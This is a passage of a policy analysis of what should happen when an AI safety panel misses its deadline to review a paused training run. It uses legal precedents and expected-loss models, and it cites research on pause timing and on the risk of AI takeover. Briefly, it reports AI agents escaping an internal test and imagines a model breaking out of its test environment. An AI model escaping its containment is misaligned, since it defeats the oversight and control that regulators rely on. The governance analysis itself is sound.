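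| Chance that a full review confirms the pause (*r*) | Developer's gain from stalling, lapse rule | Rival's gain, persistence rule | Rival's gain, escalation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $6 million | $27 million | $81 million |
| 50 percent | $30 million | $15 million | $45 million |
| 80 percent | $48 million | $6 million | $18 million |

If stalling costs $10 million in legal fees and damaged relations with the regulator, the developer stalls in the second and third rows but not the first. A rival stalls in the first two rows under a persistence rule and in all three under an escalation rule.

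The gap between the last two columns is probably too small, because the persistence formula treats a continuing pause and a confirmed halt as equally valuable to the rival. If the rival values a halt at $300 million and a continuing pause at only $100 million, preventing a decision means giving up a chance at the more valuable outcome. At *r* = 50 percent, its $15 million gain under the persistence rule becomes a $15 million loss. Under an escalation rule, the rival has no such reason to want a decision, because a missed deadline also produces a halt.

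### Which cases end in silence?

A lapse rule rewards stalling most when the developer expects to lose, so missed deadlines become more common when the evidence of danger is strongest. Suppose a regulator orders 100 pauses, 50 with weak evidence and an *r* of 10 percent, and 50 with strong evidence and an *r* of 80 percent.

| | All developers cooperate | Developers stall when it pays |
|---|---|---|
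| Weak cases that lapse | 10 | 10 |
| Strong cases that lapse | 10 | 25 |
| Lapsed cases that a full review would have confirmed | 9 of 20 | 21 of 35 |

Among runs that restart by default, stalling raises the share that the panel would have kept stopped from less than half to 60 percent. Investors, customers and other governments would therefore be wrong to treat a lapsed pause as a sign that the model is safe.

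The formula leaves out the cost of idle chips before day 60. That cost gives a developer with a good case another reason to cooperate, because the panel could then lift the pause on day 30. Including the cost would concentrate stalling even more among developers with poor cases.

However, *r* measures what the panel would decide, and the panel could be wrong. If it tends to confirm pauses on thin evidence, a developer with a harmless model also has reason to stall. A lapse rule would then end some pauses that the panel would have wrongly confirmed.

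Under a persistence rule the pattern reverses, and missed deadlines would be more common for harmless models, because rivals gain most from delay when the pause was probably a mistake. But a rival usually has less power to cause delay than the developer, which holds the logs and the model. The rival can send the panel long submissions, make new allegations late in the review or lobby, but the panel can ignore most of this. A rival might therefore raise the chance of no decision from 20 percent to only 25 percent, instead of 50. Its gain in the first row would then fall from $27 million to $4.5 million, which is less than it would spend on causing the delay.

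A legislature could cause much more delay than a rival by not funding the reviewing body. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023) describes how Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to process an application for a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, and then repeatedly failed to fund the work. By 2012 the Department of Energy, the applicant, had about $25 million left and estimated that it needed $14 million a month. The commission missed the deadline. Politicians who wanted AI pauses to lapse, or to continue, could similarly get that result by underfunding the review panel, without voting on any particular model. Finke's concern about lobbying before a treaty expires applies here too, since each side can work out from the default what to lobby for.

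### Restarting the clock

A developer under a persistence rule normally wants a decision. But one that expects to lose may prefer to wait, because a provisional pause leaves some hope and involves no official finding that its model is dangerous. If the regulator would also rather avoid a difficult decision, the two can agree to delay.

California, Oregon and the power company PacifiCorp made an agreement about dams on the Klamath River. A company that wants a federal license for a dam must first ask the state to certify that the project meets water-quality standards. Under the Clean Water Act, a state that "fails or refuses to act" within a reasonable time, which can't exceed one year, loses its power to grant or deny that certification.

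PacifiCorp's license dated from 1954 and expired in 2006. In a 2010 settlement, the company and the two states agreed that PacifiCorp would withdraw and refile its requests for certification whenever necessary to keep the one-year review period from running out. For more than a decade, it sent a one-page letter each year withdrawing the request and resubmitting the same one, although the request was complete and ready for review.

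The states kept their power over the project. PacifiCorp kept running the dams, which did not meet modern environmental standards, on interim annual licenses. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation is downstream, was not a party to the settlement and asked FERC in 2012 to rule that the states had missed their deadline. FERC called the delay regrettable but treated each letter as a new request that started a new one-year deadline.

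In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019), the D.C. Circuit disagreed. It held that the letters were not new requests and that both states had lost their power to certify the project. Other projects were also held up. When the parties filed their briefs, 27 of the 43 license applications before FERC were waiting for a state's certification, four of them for more than ten years.

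An AI regulator and a developer could make a similar deal. Suppose the law gives the regulator 30 days to answer a request to restart training, and the pause order lets the developer keep using the unfinished model inside the company. If the developer withdraws and refiles its request every 29 days, the regulator never has to decide and the developer can keep using the model. Like the tribe, outsiders who might suffer from that use would have no part in the deal.

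Later decisions left room for the tactic. California's water board told two other hydroelectric operators that it could not certify their projects until they completed an environmental review. The operators did not supply the necessary material but withdrew and refiled their requests year after year, and each time the board sent a letter setting a new deadline. One operator later argued that the board had lost its power over certification as a result. In *Nevada Irrigation District v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because there was no evidence of an agreement to evade the deadline. The court described *Hoopa Valley* as "a very narrow decision flowing from a fairly egregious set of facts."

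Applicants may also want the extra time themselves. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC's Clean Water Action Section 401 Waiver Analysis Continues to Evolve* (2021) describes a Vermont case in which FERC concluded that the applicant had withdrawn and refiled to give itself more time to consider its studies.

An outsider would find it hard to prove that a regulator and a developer have agreed to delay, especially if nothing is in writing. The test in a law on AI pauses should therefore be whether the facts have changed. If the developer refiles a request with no new test results or safeguards, the original deadline should continue to run. The FRONTIER Act's limit on repeat orders applies a similar test to the regulator.

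### Orders that postpone the default

FERC had its own way of avoiding a deadline set by the Natural Gas Act. The Act requires people who object to a FERC order, such as a pipeline approval, to ask FERC to reconsider before they can go to court. If FERC does not act within 30 days, they can treat the request as denied and sue, which is a form of deemed refusal.

FERC avoided the deadline by issuing "tolling orders", which granted requests for reconsideration only to give the agency more time. The objectors had neither a denial to challenge nor an answer to their arguments. Asking for reconsideration doesn't automatically stop a project, so a pipeline company could keep building while its opponents waited.

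The D.C. Circuit ended the practice in *Allegheny Defense Project v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2020). According to Justia's summary, the court held that tolling orders could not prevent a deemed denial, and let objectors sue after 30 days of inaction. JD Supra's *Update FERC Revises Tolling Order* reports that FERC then changed its notices to acknowledge that objectors could sue, while keeping open the possibility of a later order answering their arguments. FERC's chairman and another commissioner also asked Congress for a reasonable amount of extra time.

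An AI panel under a lapse rule might try the same thing on day 59 by "confirming" the pause only to consider it further. Under a rule of deemed refusal, it might use such an order to keep a developer from appealing. The law should list the decisions that satisfy the deadline, such as confirming the pause, lifting it or allowing training under stated conditions. If legislators want to permit extensions, they should say so and limit their length.

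### Silence with a warning letter

Federal law gives the Secretary of the Interior 45 days to approve or disapprove a compact, an agreement between a tribe and a state about gambling on the tribe's land. To force a decision, Congress provided that if the Secretary does neither, the compact takes effect to the extent that it is lawful.

Secretaries have instead used silence as a third choice. Washburn (2018), in *Agency Pragmatism in Addressing Law's Failure*, counts more than 75 times since 1996 that the Secretary let a compact take effect by silence while sending a letter objecting to parts of it on legal grounds. Washburn traces the practice to a 1996 Supreme Court decision that struck down part of the law, and calls it a creative response to a broken system.

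The practice has since become more common. *How 'Approval by Operation of Law' Became the Default in 2026* (2026), an analysis from a trade publication, gives examples from Kansas, Washington, Montana and California. It suggests that the department may want to save staff time and avoid lawsuits over terms it has endorsed. Tribes know when their compacts will take effect, but a court may later find a term unlawful. *Interior Lets UKB, Kialegee Oklahoma Gaming Compacts Take Effect* (2026) reports that two contested compacts took effect this way although Oklahoma's legislature had never ratified them.

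The warning letters did not always change behavior. In its letter rejecting California's compact with the Middletown Rancheria tribe, the Bureau of Indian Affairs (2022) complained that the state had kept demanding the same kind of land-use rules despite repeated warnings, some of them in letters that accompanied approval by silence. The state had little reason to change its demands while compacts containing them continued to take effect.

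Under a lapse rule, a divided or nervous AI panel could likewise let the pause expire and send the developer a letter expressing serious concern about the model. The members would avoid blame for stopping the run and could point to the letter if something went wrong, but the developer would be free to ignore it. For casinos, the words "to the extent that it is lawful" let a court correct a bad term later. If an AI rule said training may resume "to the extent that it is safe", the developer would have to judge whether resuming was safe, which the panel had avoided doing.

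### Do rushed decisions turn out worse?

A deadline may also change the decisions reviewers do make. The best-known evidence comes from drug approvals. Since 1992 the FDA has collected fees from drug companies in return for promising faster reviews. By 2008 it aimed to decide 90 percent of new applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs.

In a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved shortly before these deadlines with drugs approved at other times. They counted how many later had a serious safety problem, meaning that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on a drug label.

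The FDA disputed the data, and Carpenter issued corrected figures a few months later. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both versions:

| | Approved near a deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Problem rate, original study | 14 percent | 3 percent |
| Problem rate, corrected | 15 percent | 5 percent |
| Number of drugs, corrected | 88 | 226 |

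The gap remained after the correction, but the ratio fell from nearly five to three. The counts are also small, at about 13 of 88 drugs (15 percent) and 11 of 226 (5 percent), so reclassifying a few drugs could change the result noticeably. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings and said that the FDA's own records had missed some of them too.

FDA officials objected to the study. Janet Woodcock, a senior official, said the deadlines were guidelines that managers could miss, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency could not reproduce the study's numbers. Another official, Douglas Throckmorton, said the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline. In the corrected data, only 88 of 314 drugs did, so the two sides may have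 disagreed about which approvals counted as close to the deadline.

The dispute continued after Carpenter and other colleagues published a follow-up study in 2012. In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the study left out obvious alternative explanations and contained several clear errors. One possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them reach the deadline. These drugs would have caused more problems even without time pressure.

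The evidence is therefore suggestive but weak. It is also about pressure to decide rather than the effect of a default, because a drug doesn't reach the market when the FDA misses its date. If the finding is right, an AI panel hurrying on day 58 would make more mistakes than one with time to spare. The drug study counted only harmful approvals, so we can't tell from it whether a hurried panel would also keep more harmless models stopped.

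### Do reviewers refuse in order to be safe?

If silence counts as approval, reviewers who have run out of time may refuse an application they would otherwise have studied further. California's water board did this with two dam projects. The Turlock and Modesto irrigation districts, which operate the dams, applied for certification in January 2018. The board refused 363 days later because the districts had not begun the environmental review that state law required, and because FERC had not completed its own review. The districts resubmitted essentially the same requests, and the board refused again after 364 days. Both refusals were "without prejudice", so the districts could reapply.

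The board had a lot to lose by staying silent. When it finally certified the projects in January 2021, it attached about 45 conditions, which the districts opposed. If the board had missed its deadline, those conditions would have been only recommendations to FERC.

The Turlock Irrigation District and Modesto Irrigation District argued that the refusals were a trick. In a petition to the Supreme Court, they warned that a state could send a form letter every 364 days for as long as it wanted to delay, which would make the one-year limit meaningless. The D.C. Circuit had already ruled against them in *Turlock Irrigation District and Modesto Irrigation District v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2022), holding that a refusal is an action even if it does not settle the merits. FERC's lawyers had pointed out the opposite danger, that applicants could file incomplete requests and leave the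 state to choose between approving without the facts and losing its power to decide. FERC accepted that courts might one day treat repeated refusals as an evasion.

Other reviewers reacted differently to the same kind of default. The Interior Department usually lets casino compacts take effect and refuses only those with clear legal defects, though the Bureau of Indian Affairs lists refusals of compacts with three tribes in November 2021 alone. Before 2016, the EPA dropped most new chemicals from review instead of restricting them.

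One likely reason for the difference is that California's board had more to lose by staying silent than the Interior Department did. The board would have lost its only binding power over projects whose federal licenses can last up to 50 years. The Department could let a compact through knowing that the compact's unlawful terms had no effect. These cases suggest that reviewers refuse when they would otherwise lose control of something they consider important, but there are too few cases to show how common defensive refusals are.

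An AI panel under a lapse rule would be in a position more like the California board's, because it would lose control of the run on day 61. Its members might therefore confirm every pause they had not finished reviewing. Developers would then gain nothing by stalling, but the lapse rule would also no longer protect them. In the earlier example with 100 pauses, the panel would confirm 35 unfinished cases, of which a full review would have confirmed 21. The other 14 pauses would be confirmed by mistake, nine of them against developers that had cooperated throughout and faced weak evidence.

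### Stopping the clock

The most direct remedy for stalling is to suspend the deadline while a party withholds evidence. Suppose the regulator requests training logs by day 15 and the developer delivers them on day 35. The 20 late days don't count toward the deadline, so it moves from day 60 to day 80. The panel keeps its full time to decide, so the developer no longer raises the chance of a missed deadline by delivering late, and it pays for 20 more days of idle chips.

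The rule on dam certifications has no way to stop the clock. The limit is one year even if the applicant has supplied almost nothing, which helps explain why states and applicants turned to refiled requests and formal refusals. People have less reason to work around a deadline if it can be stopped for a good reason.

But a regulator could abuse this power by asking for something new on day 55. Under a lapse rule, each request would extend the pause, and the developer would again face a stop with no end date. The law could limit requests to evidence the developer has or can easily produce, and allow only one suspension for each item. If the two sides dispute whether an item is really missing, someone outside the agency should decide within a day or two.

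Stopping the clock does less under a persistence rule, because the run stays off anyway. There it mainly excuses the panel for being late.

### Checking that the file is complete

A completeness check at the start of the review makes it harder for either side to falsely claim later that the file is incomplete. For example, the panel could have until day 5 to list everything it needs. When the developer says it has delivered the last item, the panel would have three days to name anything missing. After that, the law would treat the file as complete, and only a newly discovered danger would justify another request that stops the clock.

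A public record of this check would also help expose an arrangement like the one on the Klamath. PacifiCorp's request had been complete for more than a decade, while the Turlock and Modesto districts had not begun their environmental review. An outsider could have seen that difference in such a record without having to prove an agreement to delay.

The check cannot measure quality, so a developer could deliver every item on the list in a form that takes months to understand, or hide one important test among thousands of routine ones. The list should therefore require usable access, such as a working copy of the model in a secure environment and an engineer who can answer questions. The check should not delay the start of the 60 days, because a delay would recreate the loophole in California's building-permit law.

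### Assuming the worst about missing evidence

In court, a judge or jury can sometimes infer that evidence a party withheld would have hurt that party's case. Similarly, if a developer refused to hand over the logs from the day-0 test, a panel reviewing an AI pause could assume that the logs confirmed the danger.

This would deter fewer developers than it seems to. Suppose the inference is so strong that the panel, whenever it reaches a decision, confirms the pause against a developer that stalled. With the earlier numbers, a stalling developer still has a 50 percent chance of resuming its run, because the panel makes no decision half the time. A developer with *r* = 50 percent would have had a 60 percent chance by cooperating, so it now loses by stalling. A developer with *r* = 80 percent would have had only a 36 percent chance, so stalling still raises its chance by 14 points. That gain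 is worth $28 million, well above the $10 million cost.

The inference therefore fails to deter the developers with the most to hide, unless it also speeds up the decision. It might do so if the panel could vote as soon as a developer missed its date for handing over evidence, without waiting for the logs. Developers would then gain less by stalling, and the review would be less likely to pass its deadline without a decision. The law should excuse a developer that lost data by accident or never had it, and should apply the same inference to a regulator that withholds the records of its own test.

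Refusing to consider late evidence is a related penalty, but it suits a safety review less well. In the D.C. Circuit's 2025 decision, the irrigation district could not use some of the board's emails because it had misfiled them and produced them too late. That is reasonable in a dispute over who missed a deadline. But if a developer reported on day 58 that its model had just broken out of a test environment, the panel would need to consider the report.

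### Extensions by consent

New Hampshire lets applicants decide whether an agency can have more time. Under *Failure of Agency to Act*, in the New Hampshire Revised Statutes, an application counts as approved if the agency misses its deadline, with an exception for rules in another chapter of state law. This does not apply if the applicant has agreed in writing to extend the review. An applicant approved by default must still comply with all other laws, and can ask for written confirmation of the approval, which the agency must provide within 14 days.

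If an AI pause lapses by default, requiring the developer's consent to any extension would protect it from a panel that kept granting itself more time, as FERC did with its tolling orders. A developer might agree if it expected the panel to confirm the pause on day 60 for lack of time, because with *r* = 10 percent, two more weeks of review would be well worth the wait. But if it expected the panel to stay silent, it would have no reason to agree, because it could restart training the next day. A developer that had succeeded in stalling would therefore be the least likely to consent, so the law would still need to stop the clock for missing evidence.

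The people who benefit from the deadline may not be the ones who can extend it. PacifiCorp agreed in writing to every year of delay on the Klamath, while the Hoopa Valley Tribe had no say. Under New Hampshire's rule, such an agreement would have prevented the default, but under the Clean Water Act it was the main evidence that the states had missed their deadline. An AI law that allows extensions by consent should require each one to be published, permit only one or two, and cap their total length, so that a regulator and a developer cannot agree to postpone the decision indefinitely.

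## Which default costs least when it is wrong, and can the three be combined?

Even if a law penalizes stalling, some deadlines will pass without a decision. The default is then wrong if it lets a dangerous run restart, as a lapse rule can, or keeps a harmless one off, as a persistence rule can. With the illustrative numbers below, keeping the pause for six more months does less expected harm than ending it if the chance of real danger is above about 1 percent. For five more years, that threshold rises to about 9 percent.

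### The break-even point

The comparison uses four quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the danger is real, given that the deadline passed without a decision.
- *H* is the harm if a dangerous run resumes.
- *C* is the monthly cost of a needless pause.
- *T* is the number of extra months the pause lasts.

Under a lapse rule, the expected loss is *qH*, because the harm occurs only if the danger is real. Under a persistence rule, it is (1 − *q*)*CT*, because the pause is needless only if the model is harmless. Persistence therefore costs less when

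*qH* > (1 − *q*)*CT*

Collecting the terms with *q* on the left gives *q*(*H* + *CT*) > *CT*, so persistence is better when

*q* > *CT* / (*H* + *CT*)

As an invented example, suppose a month of needless pause does 1 unit of harm and a dangerous restart does 600, as much as 50 years of needless pause. The threshold is then 6/606, or about 1 percent, if the pause lasts six more months, and rises to 60/660, or about 9 percent, if it lasts 60.

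At a *q* of 5 percent, the expected loss would be 30 units from a lapse, 5.7 from a six-month pause, and 57 from a five-year pause. A pause of about 32 months would have the same expected loss as a lapse.

The same formula applies to an escalation rule, with a larger *T*. A ten-year halt would beat a lapse only if *q* were above about 17 percent. The halt could not beat a shorter pause in this comparison, because both prevent the same harm. Its only advantage would be that the panel could not later lift the pause by mistake.

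Judges face a similar choice when someone asks for an order before trial. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a dispute between a supplier and a distributor it had dropped, Posner (1986) multiplied the chance that each decision would be a mistake by the harm that mistake would cause. A judge should grant the order if the result is larger for refusing it than for granting it.

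A judge has usually heard some evidence by then, but a panel may not have, so *q* depends on why the panel was silent. If the panel never opened the file, *q* is the same as on day 0. If the developer stalled, *q* is probably higher, because developers that expect to lose gain the most from stalling. Legislators have to choose the default before they know why a panel will be silent.

### What the formula leaves out

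The formula holds only if a persistence rule prevents all of the harm. The rule would prevent less if the panel later lifted the pause by mistake, or if a rival trained an equally dangerous model in the meantime. If the rule prevents only a share *f* of the harm, the threshold becomes *CT* / (*fH* + *CT*).

| Share of the harm that the pause prevents | Threshold for a 6-month pause | Threshold for a 60-month pause |
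|---|---|---|
| All | 1 percent | 9 percent |
| Half | 2 percent | 17 percent |
| A tenth | 9 percent | 50 percent |

A pause on one developer could fall in the bottom row if its competitors keep training similar models. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, so a five-year American pause would give Chinese developers time to catch up. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have weaker models to copy or steal. That argument works better for an industry-wide pause than for a pause on one training run. But if the danger came from a flaw specific to the paused model, a competitor's progress would not recreate it, and the top row would be a better fit.

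Rivals might also pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Losing control of the AI harms both states, and that harm can exceed the value of winning, so each has a selfish reason to consider a pause.

The formula also ignores whether officials can correct a mistake. The panel can end a needless pause next month, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a technology that developers and regulators learn about both by expanding it and by waiting. Because expansion is irreversible in their model, holding back preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives. This favors persistence more strongly than the formula does if waiting is likely to bring news, but the option is worth little if nobody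 is testing the paused model.

Another problem is that nobody knows *T* on day 60. Suppose nine pauses in ten would last six more months and the tenth would last 60 more. The average would be 11.4 months, which nearly doubles the threshold, to 1.9 percent. A few forgotten cases can therefore account for much of the cost of a persistence rule.

*H* depends on whether the default restarts training or permits release, because the developer can keep the model in an isolated environment during training. If isolation cut the expected harm from 600 to 30, the threshold for a six-month pause on training would be about 17 percent, while the threshold for release would still be 1 percent. On these numbers, a law could reasonably let a pause on training lapse while a ban on release continued. But OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test in July 2026, so isolation may fail.

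Release also makes later mistakes harder to detect because, as Khan points out, developers cannot observe incidents involving a model once its weights are public. But withholding a model doesn't eliminate the harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models decisions about releasing weights, subtracts both a yearly penalty for delay and the harm that accumulates before release.

### The case against long pauses

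The most forceful argument that delay is harmful is that people die during it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging.

He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If everyone's risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. On these figures, launching superintelligence at once would increase average life expectancy compared with never launching it, unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97 percent.

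Bostrom does not conclude that developers should always launch at once, because waiting can make the launch safer. In his basic timing model, the best delay depends on the initial risk and on how quickly safety research reduces it. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. His formula then gives these delays:

| Initial risk that a launch kills everyone | Best delay |
|---|---|
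| 5 percent | None |
| 20 percent | About 8 months |
| 50 percent | About 9 years |

He finds that long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes moderate progress. If research is fast, a short delay is enough, and if research achieves almost nothing, people die during the delay while AI becomes hardly any safer.

The timing of the pause matters too. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks and months after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favors reaching that point quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment. His argument supports holding a finished model for a short time and counts against an open-ended stop early in training.

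He also describes how a short moratorium could become permanent if officials decided "not today" each time the launch date arrived and set a new one. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but worries about an international body with broad discretion over timing. A treaty council under a persistence rule would be such a body, and the pause would continue even if it never set a new date.

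Bostrom's daily death toll can go into the break-even formula. Suppose the paused run would lead to a superintelligence that would prevent all deaths. A six-month pause would then result in about 31 million deaths, and a five-year pause in about 310 million. If a dangerous run would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, the break-even thresholds would be about 0.4 percent and 4 percent. Even on these assumptions, which favor haste, a small chance of disaster would justify a short pause.

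But *q* in that calculation is the chance that the run would kill everyone, which is much smaller than the chance that the model can break into computers. An ordinary training run also has much less at stake, whether it continues or pauses. Pausing it might not delay superintelligence by even a day, because another developer could build it first.

### The case for accepting delay

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly their own well-being. Many people care about future generations, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in exchange for a 1,000-year life. He argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

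Bostrom says his paper leaves out future generations. He notes that his 2003 work, which included them, concluded instead that even very long delays can be worthwhile in theory if they make extinction less likely.

Counting future people makes *H* far larger. If *H* were 60,000 instead of 600, the threshold for a five-year pause would fall from 9 percent to 0.1 percent. Almost any warning would then justify stopping a run for years, even a test result that was almost certainly false. A permanent ban would also deprive future people of whatever superintelligence could have given them, so this view does not support keeping a pause forever. The case for a long pause depends mainly on how much safer the world becomes during it.

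In an example from the AI Futures Project, waiting helps a great deal. Developing AI at full speed would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Limiting how much risk each company could take would reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group suggests a cap of around 1 percent per company per month, which it admits is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

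If the risks are anywhere near that level, a few months of delay does little harm by comparison. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, told Semafor that anyone who wants the benefits of AI must "avoid the risks involved". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's percentages are illustrative judgments, and others put the risk much lower. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent.

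Gan builds a model around the group's example and derives the value of one more month of waiting:

value of a month = *mA* − *w*

Here *m* is the protection that a month of safety research adds, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger from existing models during that month. If safety research achieves nothing, *m* is zero and waiting only prolongs exposure to the danger from existing models.

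With Gan's numbers, a 12-month pause at the start of the most dangerous period cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if the developer moves the computing power it was using to improve its models into safety research. If all the computing power goes to serving customers instead, safety knowledge grows less than a quarter as fast. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's example, so these results show what the example implies and are not independent evidence for it.

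Gan also disagrees with Bostrom about timing. In the basic version of Gan's model, the earliest pause is best because it protects everything that follows. A later pause does noticeably better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings lose their value as models change.

In both models, the benefit of a pause comes from what researchers learn during it. A persistence rule under which chips sit idle and no one reads the file has the drawbacks Bostrom describes and few of the benefits Gan calculates.

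### What each rule costs with a good panel and a bad one

Legislators could combine the defaults so that the outcome depends less on how well the panel works. Suppose again that *q* is 5 percent, *C* is 1 and *H* is 600. A working panel has a 30 percent chance of settling the case correctly in each month after day 60, while a stuck panel has a 2 percent chance. The expected losses are:

| Rule after day 60 | Working panel | Stuck panel |
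|---|---|---|
| Immediate lapse | 30 | 30 |
| One-month extension, then lapse | 22 | 30.4 |
| Six-month extension, then lapse | 6.3 | 32 |
| Persistence | 3.2 | 47.5 |
| Transfer to a second body that works | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The last row assumes the handover takes a month, after which the second body settles cases as fast as a working panel. Persistence does the least harm of the rules if the panel works and the most if it is stuck, because the average pause then lasts another 50 months.

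### One extension, then lapse

In the day-60 example, where the panel split four to four, a single extension would keep the run paused until day 90 and then let it restart unless five members had voted to confirm the pause. Khan suggested a time-limited extension for late evaluations before release in his reply to OpenAI.

An extension keeps a sound pause from ending just because the panel needs a few more days. The abstaining member could wait for testers to repeat the day-0 test, and the developer would know how long it might have to wait to restart if the panel never decided.

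The extension also creates a second deadline that the panel can miss. Reviewers might treat day 90 as the real deadline from the start, and a developer that expects to lose would try to use up the extra month too. An extension that is too short achieves little. In the table, a one-month extension provides less than a third of the benefit of persistence with a working panel, while a six-month one provides nearly 90 percent. With a stuck panel, the six-month extension is only 2 units worse than an immediate lapse.

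The extension should be automatic. If it needed five votes, the members who wanted the run to restart could block it just as they blocked confirmation.

### A default that depends on who caused the delay

A law could keep the pause in force if the developer caused the delay, and let it lapse if the regulator or panel did. A developer could then no longer gain a restart by handing over its logs late, and an agency could no longer prolong a pause by neglecting the case.

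The rule creates disputes about fault. If the regulator asked for new logs on day 40 and the developer delivered them on day 58, each could blame the other. In the day-60 example, nobody is at fault because the members split over unclear evidence. The law would need another default for honest disagreement like this.

Who is at fault for a missed deadline also doesn't reliably show how dangerous the model is. Stalling by the developer is a warning sign, but a panel that misses the deadline because it is understaffed has learned nothing about the model. If the panel's failure lets a dangerous training run restart, the public suffers for the government's mistake.

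When the government is at fault, a better remedy would be to continue the pause and have the government pay for the developer's idle chips. With the numbers above, six months of payments would cost 6 units, compared with an expected loss of 30 from an immediate restart. Payments should begin only after the developer has delivered everything the panel requested, or the developer would be paid for its own delay.

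### A second decision-maker

The case could pass to another decision-maker on day 60, as a case can after a deemed refusal in New South Wales. A single expert adjudicator could not produce a tied vote, and a law could forbid abstentions, so a deadlocked panel would no longer prevent a decision.

But escalation to an adjudicator gives panel members a new reason to avoid a decision. If the adjudicator had a record of lifting pauses, the four members who wanted the run to restart would gain by refusing to compromise. Members who feared blame could also pass every difficult case to the adjudicator.

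The good result in the table depends entirely on the second body settling cases faster than a stuck panel. If the second body also had only a 2 percent chance of settling the case each month, the expected loss would be about 48 units, slightly worse than leaving the case with the stuck panel.

### A rising majority

Another option is to require more votes each time the panel renews the pause. Five votes on day 60 would be no help in the example, so the series would have to start lower:

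| Date | Votes needed to continue the pause | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | 4 | The pause continues |
| Day 90 | 5 | The abstaining member decides |
| Day 120 | 6 | At least one member who voted to lift must also change sides |

This prevents a pause from lasting years through inertia, because its supporters must keep winning votes. It also gives a minority more power over time, since four members could restart the run on day 120.

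The expected-loss comparison supports raising the required majority only if the danger now looks less likely. The panel can't recover the months already lost, so the loss from another month of pause is roughly the same on day 120 as on day 60.

Suppose *q* is 5 percent on day 60, and testers run one test a month that would catch a real danger half the time. After three clean tests, *q* falls to about 0.7 percent. If nobody runs a test, *q* stays at 5 percent. The required majority should therefore rise after each clean test and stay the same when a month passes without one.

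Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about fixed delays. In one version of his model, decision-makers launch sooner if repeated tests go well and wait longer if they go badly, which they can't do if the date is fixed in advance. The model assumes crude tests that usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. He adds that testing has value only if decision-makers act on the results, which they haven't done when a deadline passes without a decision.

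### Easing the pause in steps

A pause can also end gradually. From day 60, the developer could test a saved copy of the model in an isolated environment. It might then resume training on a quarter of its chips, with weekly tests, and later use all of them. Releasing the model would require a separate decision.

Other proposals ease limits on the whole industry in this way. Finke imagines raising a treaty's ceiling on training in small steps. The AI Futures Project sees a complete pause as a stopgap until rules allow some training to resume. In its example, companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they would publish.

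If the pause is eased in steps, a divided panel doesn't have to choose between a full stop and a full restart, so it may find it easier to agree. The permitted work would also produce evidence and reduce the losses from waiting.

Koh and Sanguanmoo provide some theoretical support by comparing policies for a regulator that doesn't fully know what the developer knows or wants. They prove that a cap on how fast the technology can grow, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case outcome. It is also the only policy with this worst-case outcome that the regulator would still have reason to follow later. The proof assumes a regulator that responds to new evidence, so it offers little support for a timetable that advances while the panel is silent.

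Slower training reduces danger only if researchers use the extra time to find and fix problems. Gan separates the danger of operating a model for another month from the danger of giving it new abilities. Training at a quarter of the speed still gives the model the same new abilities, but over more months.

The main risk with this rule is that, if each step took effect by default, three missed deadlines could take a run from isolated tests to full training without anyone deciding that it was safe. Without a decision, only the isolated tests should therefore go ahead on day 60, and each later step should require a clean test result.

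### All three defaults in one law

These rules can work together. In the day-60 example, the pause could continue automatically until day 90 while outside testers examined a saved copy. If five members still could not agree, the case would go to an adjudicator with a deadline of day 120. If that deadline also passed in silence, the default would depend on the evidence:

| Evidence on day 120 | Default |
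|---|---|
| Outside testers completed the agreed tests and found no danger | The pause on training lapses, but the ban on release continues |
| The tests found a danger or are unfinished | The whole pause continues, and the government pays for idle chips if it caused the delay |
| The developer refused to allow the tests | The pause becomes a confirmed halt, which the developer can appeal |

The developer could obtain a restart by cooperating, even if no official responded. The public would not face an untested restart just because the panel was busy. The harshest default would apply only to a developer that had blocked the review, and that developer could still ask an appeal body to examine whether its refusal was justified.

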